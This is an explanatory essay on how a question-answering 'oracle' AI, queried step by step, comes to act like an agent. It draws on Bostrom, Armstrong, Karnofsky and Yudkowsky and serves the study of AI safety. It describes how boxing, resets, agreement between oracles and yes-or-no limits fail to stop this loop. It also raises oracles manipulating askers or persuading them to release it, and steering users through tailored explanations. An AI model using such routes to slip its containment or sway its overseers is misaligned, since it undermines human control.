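# Turning an oracle into a genie by repeatedly asking which action to take next

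## Oracles, genies and the loop that connects them

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Researchers who worry about what a very capable AI might do have long considered this a cautious design because it keeps the intelligence but leaves out the ability to act. But a person can ask an oracle which action to take next, take it, report what happened and ask again. Together, the oracle and the person then behave like an AI that acts. People have argued about this arrangement since at least 2005 and still disagree about how much of the danger of an AI that acts it brings back.

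### Four types of AI

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorts possible advanced AIs into four "castes" in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions, and a pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle that handles only arithmetic. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. Bostrom compares this to ordering a pizza, where the customer gives a short instruction, other people handle the baking and delivery, and nothing more happens until someone orders again.

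A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range objectives. An automated trading system, which buys and sells all day without waiting for orders, is a small-scale example. A reader suggested it in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), an online reading-group guide to the chapter. The fourth type is the tool, which Bostrom describes as a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour. A tool AI works out information or plans and displays them for a person to use or discard, as a spreadsheet does with the total of a column.

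These everyday examples show how each type works but not how much is at stake. A calculator is harmless because it can do so little, whereas Bostrom normally uses "oracle" to mean a superintelligent question-answerer, one whose abilities far exceed any human's in every domain.

The four types also overlap. "Oracle" describes a system's output and "tool" describes its internal workings, so a system can be both, as a calculator is. Grace points out that an oracle could equally be an agent, which is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them, if its builders let it act only by answering. Two people can therefore agree about oracles in general while having different machines in mind.

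### How one type can stand in for another

Bostrom thinks the differences between oracles, genies and sovereigns are less fundamental than they seem. A genie whose owner only ever commands it to answer questions is in effect an oracle. Someone with an oracle can ask for the easiest way to get a command carried out, then follow its step-by-step instructions to achieve what a genie would have achieved. The oracle could even print the source code for a genie. Limiting it to yes-or-no answers would not rule this out, because a patient user could extract the code one symbol at a time by asking whether the first symbol is a zero, then whether the second is.

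Genies and sovereigns can also be hard to tell apart. For example, a designer could build a sovereign whose goal is to follow the spirit of the commands people would have given a genie.

In Grace's summary, every type could more or less emulate all the others. Bostrom's own passage covers oracles, genies and sovereigns but not tools. He concludes that the real difference between these three lies in the precautions available to the builders, not in what the systems could ultimately bring about. Builders can box an oracle, which means confining it physically and restricting its contact with the world to a narrow channel. They can only partly box a genie, because it needs some means of doing things, and they cannot box a sovereign at all. Similarly, giving the AI deliberately modest ambitions suits an oracle well but a sovereign hardly at all.

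On those grounds alone, an oracle would be safer than a genie, and a genie safer than a sovereign. Bostrom doubts that a genie offers much over an oracle that prints a blueprint for people to inspect and build from. He thinks the genie's extra speed would hardly justify giving up the oracle's stronger confinement. He still declines to rank the types outright, because an oracle gives its operator enormous power, and a sovereign could in principle be built to favour nobody.

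### The loop

In Bostrom's version the oracle hands over a complete set of instructions. A long plan of that kind has to anticipate whatever might go wrong on the way. Asking for one action at a time removes most of that burden, since each new question can include the result of the last answer. A single round of this loop has five steps:

1. Describe. The asker tells the oracle how things stand.
2. Ask. The asker requests the next action, usually with a goal attached.
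3. Answer. The oracle names an action.
4. Execute. The executor carries the action out.
5. Observe. Someone notes what happened, and the result goes into the next description.

The asker is whoever words the questions. The executor is the person or program that carries out the answers, and has a veto, the power to refuse a suggested action. One person may well fill both roles, but a company could easily split them, with an analyst typing the questions and a maintenance crew or a piece of software doing the work.

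Suppose a café owner finds that her freezer, which should hold −18 °C, has warmed to −9 °C. She tells the oracle this, adds that the door closes properly and the motor is running, and asks what to do next to lower the temperature without paying for a repair. The oracle answers that she should unplug the freezer, pull it away from the wall and brush the dust off the coils at the back. She does so and plugs it back in, but some hours later the display has dropped by only one degree, to −10 °C.

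So she asks again, adding that she has done the cleaning with disappointing results and that there is a sheet of ice on the inside of the back panel, which she hadn't mentioned the first time. The oracle tells her to move the food to her other freezer and leave the faulty one switched off overnight with its door open. By the following evening the faulty freezer is back at −18, and she stops asking.

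The oracle never touched the freezer, but it chose the changes made to it, picking the second based on the result of the first, and the freezer ended up as the owner wanted. From the outside, this is what a genie does. It carries out a command (here, a cold freezer and no repair bill) and then pauses. If she had kept the loop going indefinitely, with a standing instruction to keep the café profitable, she and the oracle together would have looked more like a small sovereign.

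### Three kinds of question

Both of the owner's questions were recommendation questions, which ask which action is best for a stated goal. She could instead have asked a forecast question, about what would happen if someone took a given action. For example, she could have asked what the freezer would read the next evening if she left it off overnight. She could also have asked an imitation question, about what some person or system would do in the situation, such as what an experienced refrigeration engineer would try next.

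Any of the three can drive the loop, though forecasts leave more for the owner to do. She might list five possible actions, ask what each would lead to, compare the answers herself and pick the action with the best result. People who classify oracles have had trouble separating the types. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an overview on the discussion site where much of this debate took place, distinguishes "advisors", which work out what people ought to do, from "question-answerers" and from "predictors", which only assign probabilities to future data. It concedes that a question-answerer may be difficult to tell from an advisor.

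If an oracle is asked to imitate a person or system that has goals, an accurate answer will reflect those goals, whether or not the oracle has any of its own. This already happens with systems that only predict text. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen writes that he thought worries about planning inside a tool AI were mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could play the part of an agent.

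### Why oracles looked safer

In a December 2005 mailing-list message, *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom defended his earlier proposal to build an oracle. His main point was that an oracle's goal seems easier to write down. One could tell it to find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources of information, and to print the result on ten pages. Nobody could confidently specify the goal of the rival proposal at the time, an AI that would remake the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. People could also use an oracle to find out what various actions would lead to before they launched anything more ambitious. Bostrom added that he had no settled opinion on the matter.

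He was replying to Michael Wilson, another member of the list, who liked the idea more than most but had already seen the difficulty. Wilson wrote that asking an oracle for a plan allows it to "optimise reality to the maximum degree permitted by using you as intermediary". Bostrom's answer dealt mostly with who should have the right to ask questions. That is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't resolve Wilson's, because an oracle can also use a well-meaning asker as an intermediary.

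*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gave the fullest early treatment of oracles. The three Oxford researchers observed that making a superintelligent system safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected, which made a restricted system worth examining. They defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They reviewed methods for controlling one and considered how it might psychologically influence the people who talk to it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

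*Superintelligence* explains how some of the safeguards would work, and the loop affects them differently. Boxing blocks every route out of the machine except its answers, but the loop uses only those answers, so even a perfect box would not interrupt it.

Another safeguard is to have the oracle answer a single question and shut down. To ask a second question, the operators reset the machine and start a fresh run of the same program. Bostrom proposes this because an oracle that aimed at accuracy over all its future questions would have an incentive to manipulate people into asking easier ones. The reset may well remove that incentive, but it doesn't stop the loop, because the café owner's second description contains all the information about the first round that a fresh run needs.

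Operators could also run several oracles, each built a little differently and unable to communicate, and look at an answer only when all of them agree. Agreement is some evidence of honesty, because dishonest oracles could give many different false answers. Bostrom remarks that the method suits genies and sovereigns poorly, since many courses of action may serve a goal about equally well and sound systems could pick different ones. The same problem arises when operators ask oracles for recommendations. One oracle might suggest brushing the coils and another checking the door seal, even though both are honest. The method works better for forecasts, such as tomorrow evening's temperature, because they have a single correct answer.

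Checking an oracle's answers directly works best in mathematics, where a proof may take genius to find but can be verified mechanically. Checking practical advice often means following it and seeing what happens.

If the loop works, forbidding an oracle to act does not by itself stop it from acting through someone else. The oracle does not need to intend any harm. Bostrom observes that if a user follows an oracle's plan, and the plan meets the stated criterion in a disastrous way the user never meant, the result is the same as if the AI had carried it out. How readily the loop would work is open to dispute. The oracle has to be good at messy practical questions, the executor has to be willing and able to do what it suggests, and the situation has to change slowly enough to allow a round of question and answer.

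### Where the views part

The dispute also involves Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so the thesis does not cover what a wise or good being would pursue.

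In the loop, the oracle provides the skill and the question apparently provides the goal. On one view, this is enough to make an agent with any goal, and Armstrong uses the construction in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) to defend the orthogonality thesis. Another view, drawing on Holden Karnofsky's idea of tool AI, is that the system remains a tool if a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it.

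On the third view, safety depends on how the oracle arrives at its answers, and an honest predictor with no stake in the effects of its answers could respond to questions about actions and remain safe. This view underlies Scientist AI, the non-agentic system that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops it mathematically. Bengio has told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs an interview podcast, that one could then build an agent from such a predictor.

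The disagreement is partly about whether the asker's wording fixes the goal or lets other aims in. It is also about whether an oracle gains a reason to steer events when people act on its answers. The rest is about what changes when a program replaces the person who carries out the answers, and whether a veto at each step can prevent harm if whoever holds it understands the situation less well than the oracle does.

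## The view that the loop gives an agent with any goal

Armstrong uses the loop to argue against philosophers who expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to behave morally, whatever its makers wanted. Their view rules out most goals for a superintelligence. Armstrong replies that if they are right, nobody could build an oracle either, because people could use an oracle to create the combinations of intelligence and goal that these philosophers say are impossible.

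### From an oracle to an agent

The argument takes up one short passage of his paper and has five steps:

1. Suppose someone builds an oracle that accurately answers questions about the world, including questions about where a decision is likely to lead.
2. Take a second AI, of roughly human ability, that has some goal G.
3. Connect the two, so that the second AI can question the oracle.
4. Before acting, the second AI asks what each of the actions open to it would lead to.
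5. It takes the action whose forecast result best serves G.

The second AI both asks the questions and carries out the actions. It can be called the "chooser" because its main job is to pick among forecasts. Armstrong counts the oracle and the chooser together as a superintelligent AI with goal G.

The steps are the same whatever G is. So anyone who thinks a superintelligence could not have some goal must deny either that the oracle is possible or that a human-level AI could have that goal. Armstrong expects few people to deny that a human-level AI could have it, because human goals vary so much, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. He assumes that people able to build a human-level AI could give it any goal that some human has had. That leaves denying that the oracle is possible, a position he labels "no Oracle, no general planning" in the discussion under his LessWrong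 post *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012).

Any superintelligence has to plan, whatever its goal, by predicting what its actions would do and choosing among them. If only a few goals were compatible with superintelligence, that skill would have to vanish as soon as someone changed the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it more sharply in the same discussion, saying it would have to be "mysteriously impossible" to build a program that lists actions, predicts their consequences and selects by some criterion, for every criterion except one.

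Earlier in the paper, Armstrong describes a more extreme version of the loop, with no practical limits. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe, with unlimited computing power and a decent understanding of physics, that calculates how events will unfold. He borrows the idea from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 described an intellect that could compute the whole future from the present state of the world, but Armstrong's supercomputer works with probabilities. It takes no action itself but advises an obedient agent that is inside the universe and has a measurable goal. He calls the pair an "ultimate agent".

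Nobody could build such an adviser, so he adds a step in which a being with those impossible resources tries to design an AI that could run in our world and would pursue G as effectively as possible. If the design works, an effective real-world agent with goal G can exist, even though its designer cannot. Someone who disagrees has to say that the designer would fail however much time and intelligence it had. This is more a challenge to the sceptic than a proof, since nobody has shown that the designer would succeed for every G.

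### One set of forecasts, three goals

As a formula, the chooser's rule is:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | s, a) × G(o)

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, o is an outcome, and P(o | s, a) is the probability the oracle gives to that outcome if the chooser takes that action. G(o) is a score for how well the outcome serves the goal. For each action, the chooser multiplies the probability of every outcome by its score and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total, which is what "argmax" means. The chooser also supplies the scores and the list of actions.

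Suppose a baker can bake 60, 100 or 150 loaves tomorrow. She asks the oracle how much profit and waste each batch would bring, then works out the last column herself.

| Loaves baked | Forecast profit | Forecast wasted loaves | Profit minus £2 per wasted loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | £100 | 0 | £100 |
| 100 | £150 | 5 | £140 |
| 150 | £190 | 30 | £130 |

She bakes 150 loaves if she wants the most profit, 60 if she wants the least waste, and 100 if she minds each wasted loaf as much as losing £2. The oracle, the questions and the answers are the same in all three cases. Any penalty between £1.60 and £10 per wasted loaf leads her to bake 100, while a lower one leads to 150 and a higher one to 60.

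The forecasts in the table are averages, which are enough for these goals because each is a sum of profit and waste with fixed weights. A baker who wanted to avoid losing money on any day would also have to ask for the chance of a loss with each batch.

Armstrong's informal test for whether a system has a goal is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The profit-seeking baker passes this test with the oracle's help. The forecasts for a wet Monday and for the day of a street festival differ, so she bakes different batches, but on both days she makes the most profit available. The oracle alone fails the test, because the outcome changes when a baker with a different goal asks the questions.

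The oracle never has to judge whether waste matters more than money. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, makes this point with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. How many paperclips a policy would produce is a question of fact, and so is which policy would produce a lot of them. Even if moral truths exist and the oracle could state them all, a chooser that never asks about them would act the same way.

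One might object that the chooser could change its mind. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a generally intelligent agent, like a thoughtful person, could reflect on its goals and revise them. On their account, the orthogonality thesis holds only for intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense. The objection has some force against the pair as Armstrong describes it, because a chooser of human ability might well have second thoughts about G. But the chooser need not be that capable. For the baker's three goals, it could be a spreadsheet that picks the largest number in a column, which has no means of reconsidering them. The objection is stronger for goals that take judgement to recognise, such as running a fair business, because a chooser able to apply such a goal might also be able to question it.

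### Yes-or-no answers

A user can also run the loop with yes-or-no questions, like those that could extract a genie's source code. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) treats a yes-or-no oracle as the extreme case of an oracle with few permitted answers, a design meant to keep the oracle from persuading people to release it. The restriction may help with that, but the user can still choose actions with the oracle's answers. Each answer can halve the number of options left, so ten answers are enough to single out one of 1,024.

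Say the baker makes ten kinds of bread and has to decide which to sell tomorrow. Each kind is either on the menu or off it, which gives 1,024 possible menus. She asks whether the most profitable menu includes rye, then whether it includes sourdough, and so on down the list. After ten answers she has the whole menu. (If two menus could tie for first place she should say which one she means, or the answers might mix them up.)

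These questions require more of the oracle than the table did, because it must work out which menu is best before it can answer even the one about rye. If the oracle would only compare two menus at a time, the baker could still find the best one, but each answer would eliminate only one menu, so she would need 1,023 answers. At five seconds a question, that would take about 85 minutes, compared with 50 seconds for the ten questions. Short answers therefore slow her down very little as long as the oracle searches for the best menu itself.

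### When there are too many actions to list

Armstrong has the chooser ask about "different" actions without saying where the list of actions comes from. Sometimes the list is easy to make. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, so someone who knew only the rules could ask a perfect oracle about each one and play perfectly.

Most practical problems have too many possible plans to check one by one. If the baker picks one of three batch sizes every day for thirty days, she has 3³⁰ possible plans, or about 206 trillion. At one forecast a second, checking them all would take about 6.5 million years. For a problem such as curing a disease, nobody could list all the possible plans.

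The chooser could think of a dozen sensible candidate actions and ask about those. The pair would then be limited to actions the chooser could have thought of by itself, but it could still do well. For example, a trader with no imagination would do extremely well with accurate forecasts of next week's share prices. The limit does weaken the claim that the pair is superintelligent in general, since inventing a good plan is often harder than recognising one.

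The other solution is for the oracle to propose the actions too. This can save a lot of work, because a good problem-solver often reasons backwards from the desired result. For example, someone who wants forty equal rolls from 3.2 kilograms of dough can divide to get 80 grams per roll, without considering the result of every possible weight.

But the formula's division of labour then no longer holds. The asker has to describe G to the oracle, so her wording matters. The oracle has to search for plans that score well on G, and that search is a large part of what makes a capable agent powerful. Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) argues that even an AI that only answers questions has to pick its answers from an enormous space of possible responses. When people ask it for plans, it searches a space of plans.

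The chooser can regain some control by asking for several proposals and a separate forecast for each, then scoring them itself. It still cannot choose a plan the oracle left out, and the scores are reliable only to the extent that the oracle is honest about its own proposals.

### Possible and likely

The argument shows that superintelligent agents with a very wide range of goals can exist if accurate oracles can. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent could hardly function. He considers the possibility of agents with other goals well supported, but says he has not proved the thesis for AIs that people could actually build. He expects the first advanced AIs to come from particular teams aiming at particular goals. In that case, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does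 not guarantee good goals. Bostrom makes a similar caveat in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, where he distinguishes what is logically possible from what would be easy in practice.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on the 2012 post, asked who would disagree with such a modest claim. He also described a world in which the claim would hardly matter. In that world, the only practical ways to build a superintelligence are to run something like evolution or to copy the brains of clever people and let the copies improve themselves, and every attempt at an oracle fails until a superintelligence already exists. The first superintelligences would then have only the goals those methods allow, even though an oracle with a chooser was possible in principle.

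The essay *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from "an AI could have almost any goal" to "we should expect AIs to have goals unrelated to ours", and says that the papers by Bostrom and Armstrong offer almost no evidence for the second statement. Intelligence and goals might be linked in practice, for instance because nearly all developers want an AI compatible with humans and it proves no harder to build than any other kind.

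That criticism of the slide is fair, and the loop doesn't help predict what goals a trained system will have. But it does make the question of likelihood easier in one respect. The pair's goal comes from the chooser, so once an accurate oracle exists, it hardly matters which goals training tends to produce. The likely goals depend instead on who can use the oracle and what they want, and far more people want to make money or win a war than to fill the universe with paperclips.

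Combining prediction with choice is also an ordinary engineering aim. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes growing interest in agents that learn how the world works and use that knowledge to guide their actions. Bostrom seems to have expected something similar. *Superintelligence 15* summarizes his view as being that people who can make a good oracle can probably also make a generally capable AI.

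It is less clear whether such agents would be efficient. Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, on which an agent with any given goal exists among all possible designs, from a strong form, on which the agent needs no complications beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. The loop supports the weak form but gives little support to the strong one, because two systems that pass questions back and forth may be slower than one system built for the purpose. In the comments under the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects to 99% confidence in the thesis for similar reasons. He doubts that every goal allows the same efficiency, and suspects that human values are a likelier exception than paperclips, in which case the failure of orthogonality would be bad news.

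### Forecasts of actions nobody has taken

To fill in her table, the baker needs three accurate forecasts, but she will see only one of them tested. If she bakes 100 loaves, she never finds out whether 150 would have earned £190. Small errors can change her decision. With the £2 penalty, 100 loaves beat 150 by only £10, so if the true waste from the large batch were 24 loaves instead of 30, with the same profit, she would have picked the wrong batch.

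Picking the highest forecast also tends to select one that is too high. If all 1,024 menus would earn £150, and the oracle's forecasts varied randomly around that figure with a standard deviation of £10, the highest forecast would be about £182. The baker would choose that menu and earn about £32 less than she expected. The shortfall grows with the number of options compared.

The method can work despite both problems. The chooser only needs forecasts that rank the actions roughly correctly, and in this example the disappointed baker does no worse than she would with any other menu. Repeating the process also helps, because each round tests the forecast for the action she took.

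A harder question is whether a machine could make such forecasts across a wide range of actions. The best reason to think so is a result about agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. It also shows how to extract that model from the agent's choice of actions alone.

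The method in effect asks an agent yes-or-no forecast questions by offering it a choice between two goals. Suppose a delivery robot is good at whatever people ask of it, and its owners want to know how often a certain ferry runs late. They tell it to achieve one of two outcomes: it raises its left arm and the ferry is then late on at most three of its next ten crossings, or it raises its right arm and the ferry is then late on more than three. A capable robot raises the arm paired with the more likely result. The owners repeat the question with other numbers in place of three and note where the robot switches arms, which gives them an estimate of how often the ferry is late without the robot having to board it.

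For an event with true probability p, the estimate is off by at most √(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))), where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. If the event has a probability of one half and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, and 0.07 for one that can handle 101. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method in a small simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The extracted model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them.

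This is close to Armstrong's argument in reverse. He starts with an oracle and gets an agent with any goal, whereas they start with an agent that can pursue many goals and get something like an oracle. They point out that an accurate model can supply good plans for "any" well-defined objective. If developers can build AIs that do whatever tasks people set them, then those AIs already contain, in some form, the forecasts the loop needs. That makes Dai's scenario less plausible but does not rule it out, because a superintelligence with one fixed goal that ignored all requests would not take part in the ferry game, and the proof would not apply to it.

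The proof also covers only a finite world that the agent can observe completely and whose rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to worlds that the agent sees only partly and to agents that act partly at random, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. An agent that cares only about its next step need not contain a world model.

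Two of the remaining gaps matter more for the loop. The agent need not have learned about very unlikely events. The original proof also assumes that the agent can always get from any state back to any other, so nothing that happens is permanent. That assumption fails for a real bakery, which can burn down. A careful asker would most want to hear about rare and irreversible results, but the proof gives the least assurance that the forecasts will cover those.

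### Recognising the goal in a forecast

The chooser also has to tell which forecast serves G best. This is easy for the baker, because profit and waste are numbers. Armstrong limits this part of his argument to measurable goals and sets aside the question of how to connect a goal to the things in the world it is about. If the baker wanted to treat her customers fairly, she might have complete forecasts of next week in the shop and still be unsure which was fairer.

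A superhuman oracle could make this harder. It might correctly forecast that an action would change the town's economy in a way the chooser has no concept for. The chooser would then have to score an outcome it did not understand.

The best reply is that the chooser can keep asking questions. The baker could find out how many customers would complain, or whether the poorest of them could still afford bread. She could even ask what she would say about each outcome after living with it for a year. Questions like these would help at least a little with most goals. Arbital suggests a reasonable standard, which is whether someone could work out how to pursue the goal if a stranger offered them a fortune to do it. Most people could make a fair attempt at being nice to somebody on those terms, but even with an oracle's help, nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

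Each follow-up question replaces part of the goal with something easier to forecast. For example, a week without complaints may mean that customers were treated fairly, or that those treated worst have stopped coming. The original argument's claim about "any goal" therefore holds only for goals that the chooser can recognise, or can replace with questions whose answers it would be content to act on.

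## The view that a person in the loop keeps the system a tool

Armstrong's chooser could be as simple as a spreadsheet. Holden Karnofsky, who was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2012, replaced it with a person and argued that having a person choose makes it a different kind of system. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), one of his three main objections was that the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumed a very capable AI would have to be an agent, even though nearly all the software he knew of worked differently.

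### A route planner for any goal

His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore the app. The app has no goal that depends on her decision, so it has no reason to trick her.

Karnofsky imagined software of this kind with a much wider range. A user would type in a goal, get instructions for reaching it, and see what would happen along the way. If following the instructions would have unwelcome results, the user could add a constraint or correct the goal.

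He contrasted this with the oracles he had read about, which he took to be either hostile agents in a box or agents with a carefully designed wish to be helpful. He argued that a tool has no wishes. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. Under Bostrom's broader definition, his tool is still an oracle, one that answers questions about what to do.

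### One line of difference

Karnofsky sketched the program in May 2011, in an email to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) agreed to publish the whole exchange. With the names simplified, the sketch looks like this:

```
1  score = build_score(request)
2  for each action in options:
3      outcome = predict(action, data)
4      value = score(outcome)
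5      if value > best_value: best_value = value, best_action = action
6  report(best_action)
```

Line 1 turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky required only that this step understand what a speaker wants as well as an ordinary person would. Line 2 goes through a fixed list of possible actions. Line 3 predicts what each would lead to, using a fixed store of data too large for any human to process. Line 4 scores the prediction, and line 5 keeps the action if it beats the best so far. After the last action, line 6 displays the best one, broken into its parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

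To get an agent, a programmer would change only the last of the six lines, to `execute(best_action)`. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose whether the program reports the best action or carries it out. He also suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions before carrying any of them out. If so, programmers would always have this choice.

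The first five lines do what Armstrong's oracle and chooser do together. Armstrong would count the whole arrangement as an agent once somebody reliably acts on the result. Karnofsky still considers it a tool, because that person can decline to act on the result.

When Karnofsky asked which line worried him, Tallinn picked line 3. He feared that a powerful enough prediction process might have side effects, such as taking over more computers to improve its answer. Karnofsky replied that people foresee the results of an action without performing it, and that a computer could do the same by evaluating a formula on fixed data. If more data would help, the tool could display a proposal for collecting it. People could stop reviewing certain kinds of proposals once experience had shown that those steps worked.

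Tallinn also pointed out that the person could easily be removed. Someone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best data packets to send over the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such an extension was probably easy to write, but he doubted that careful people would want one. He compared it to letting Google Maps drive a car, which he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do. Companies now run driverless taxis, which weakens the comparison.

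He told Tallinn that the tool would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He expected a greedy owner to use it to take over the world, but he thought it would be safe with a well-meaning owner who let other people check what she did.

### What the person adds

If whether the system is a tool depends on the last line, then what a person contributes when she replaces `execute` matters. For example, one driver might use a navigation app to help her take a wedding cake to a village hall, while another makes the same trip but obeys every instruction without thinking.

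Both drivers do the physical work of turning the wheel and carrying the cake inside. Karnofsky gave this some weight, remarking that a program that only sent data might accomplish less than a "well-funded, able-bodied human". A person who obeys without thinking still makes this contribution. But a person's labor and money make the system more effective without making it safer, and a robot could do the labor.

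The drivers can also see things missing from the app's data, such as a ford that has flooded since the morning. The obedient driver keeps about half of this advantage. She can report anything the app asks for, including the depth of the water, but she won't volunteer what nobody asked about. The sheet of ice in the café owner's freezer was also something nobody had asked about.

A person slows the loop down, which leaves time to think. The obedient driver doesn't think, but someone else can still use the delay. For example, the bakery can call while she is on the road to say that the wedding has moved.

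The first driver can also account for what her question left out. She asked for the quickest route, and the app offers a farm track that saves six minutes. She stays on the main road because she knows the potholes would ruin her three-tier sponge cake, and she cares more about the cake than the six minutes. The obedient driver may know just as much about cakes, but her knowledge can't affect the outcome unless she checks the route against it.

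The person still has the power to stop, but only in name. The obedient driver has the same brake pedal as the thoughtful one, and her employer could order her to use it, but she will never use it on her own. Even for the thoughtful driver, the brake helps only if she sees trouble coming, and it can't help after the cake has fallen on the floor.

Legal and moral responsibility survives much better. If the obedient driver hits a cyclist, the police won't normally accept the excuse that the app told her to turn. Knowing this gives people a motive to think before they act. But blame mostly comes after the harm, and it may weaken when one firm words the questions, another carries out the answers, and each blames the other.

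An executor who never reflects therefore leaves the system close to the version with `execute` in its last line, except that it runs more slowly and a person can be held responsible. Karnofsky's tool needs a person who considers the answers and understands enough for this to help. Experiments are needed to determine how well people check AI advice in practice. Yudkowsky objected that even a diligent reader would often find nothing she could check.

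### Four unexplained parts

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky counted four "magical" components in Karnofsky's sketch, meaning parts whose workings nobody had explained. They are understanding the user's goal in line 1, searching for a good action, which line 2 skips over, modeling the world to make the predictions in line 3, and producing the explanation in line 6.

Yudkowsky began with how Google Maps searches for a route. It doesn't examine every one. He would build such a program around A* search, a standard method that uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to look at first. Faster versions don't guarantee the best route, only one within a known factor of it. If that factor is 1.2 and the best route takes 50 minutes, the program may return any route of up to 60 minutes, and the details of the method determine which one. This hardly matters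 to a driver, but two plans for curing a disease could score almost equally and differ enormously in something the score ignores. The choice between them would then depend on a technicality of the search.

Karnofsky had hoped that line 3 could copy the way humans predict and run it on better hardware. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Working out what a given series of turns does to a cube is easy, but by his account researchers took 30 years to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. They did it by inventing new methods and writing code, and ordinary human planning could not have matched the result. A tool that outdid humanity at such problems would also have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much more than a route planner does.

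Yudkowsky illustrated the trouble with line 6 using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If it recommends a pawn move to avoid losing and you ask why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position with a numerical rating. You can follow any one branch, but the whole tree is too large to take in. Similarly, an oracle might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people would be unable to confirm that the protein folds as predicted.

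In both examples, a person can also check the answer by testing it. A chess player can try the move in a friendly game, and a laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells before any patient takes it. Programs such as AlphaFold can now predict the folded shapes of many proteins, but using one means trusting a second machine. Trials like these work when failure does little harm and is easy to see, so they help least with a plan that can only be tried once.

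Yudkowsky thought that fixing this by requiring plans people can understand would create a second problem as hard as the first, because the program would have to predict what its reader would believe after each possible explanation and choose among explanations on that basis. If it scores them by the accuracy of her beliefs, a forecast that comes true because she reads it can score well, as in one commenter's example of a patient's question about a disease. If it scores them by how well things turn out, a useful falsehood can score highest. Either way, line 6 now contains a small agent that acts by choosing what to tell her.

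Karnofsky responded in the comments by proposing to keep goals out of line 6. He made the proposal precise using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it by one fixed procedure, and answer questions about its effects by another. People would study the output and adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. They would repeat this process, automating more of it only after the policies had proved reliable.

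Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its sensory input with a mixture of an enormous number of programs, and that nobody would know what any of them referred to. He also doubted that a fixed procedure could be used to list a plan's important effects. If a plan frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music, the list will include this only if something in the procedure marks music as important. If the procedure lists every effect instead, the list will be too long for anyone to finish reading.

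Karnofsky granted that these problems sounded hard but thought software developers solved them regularly. He couldn't have understood a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the map on the screen showed him what it predicted. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it had predicted that someone would like a film.

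Each man was right about his own example. A fixed printout can't adapt to its reader's weaknesses, so it is less able to persuade her, but it may be unreadable. An explanation fitted to the reader is easier to follow, but it also gives the program more ways to influence her. Google Maps avoids this problem because a route is simple enough to draw, while a plan for curing cancer is probably too complex to show that way.

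Yudkowsky also disputed that software is naturally advisory. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He suggested that people overestimate how often software requires their input because those are the cases they see.

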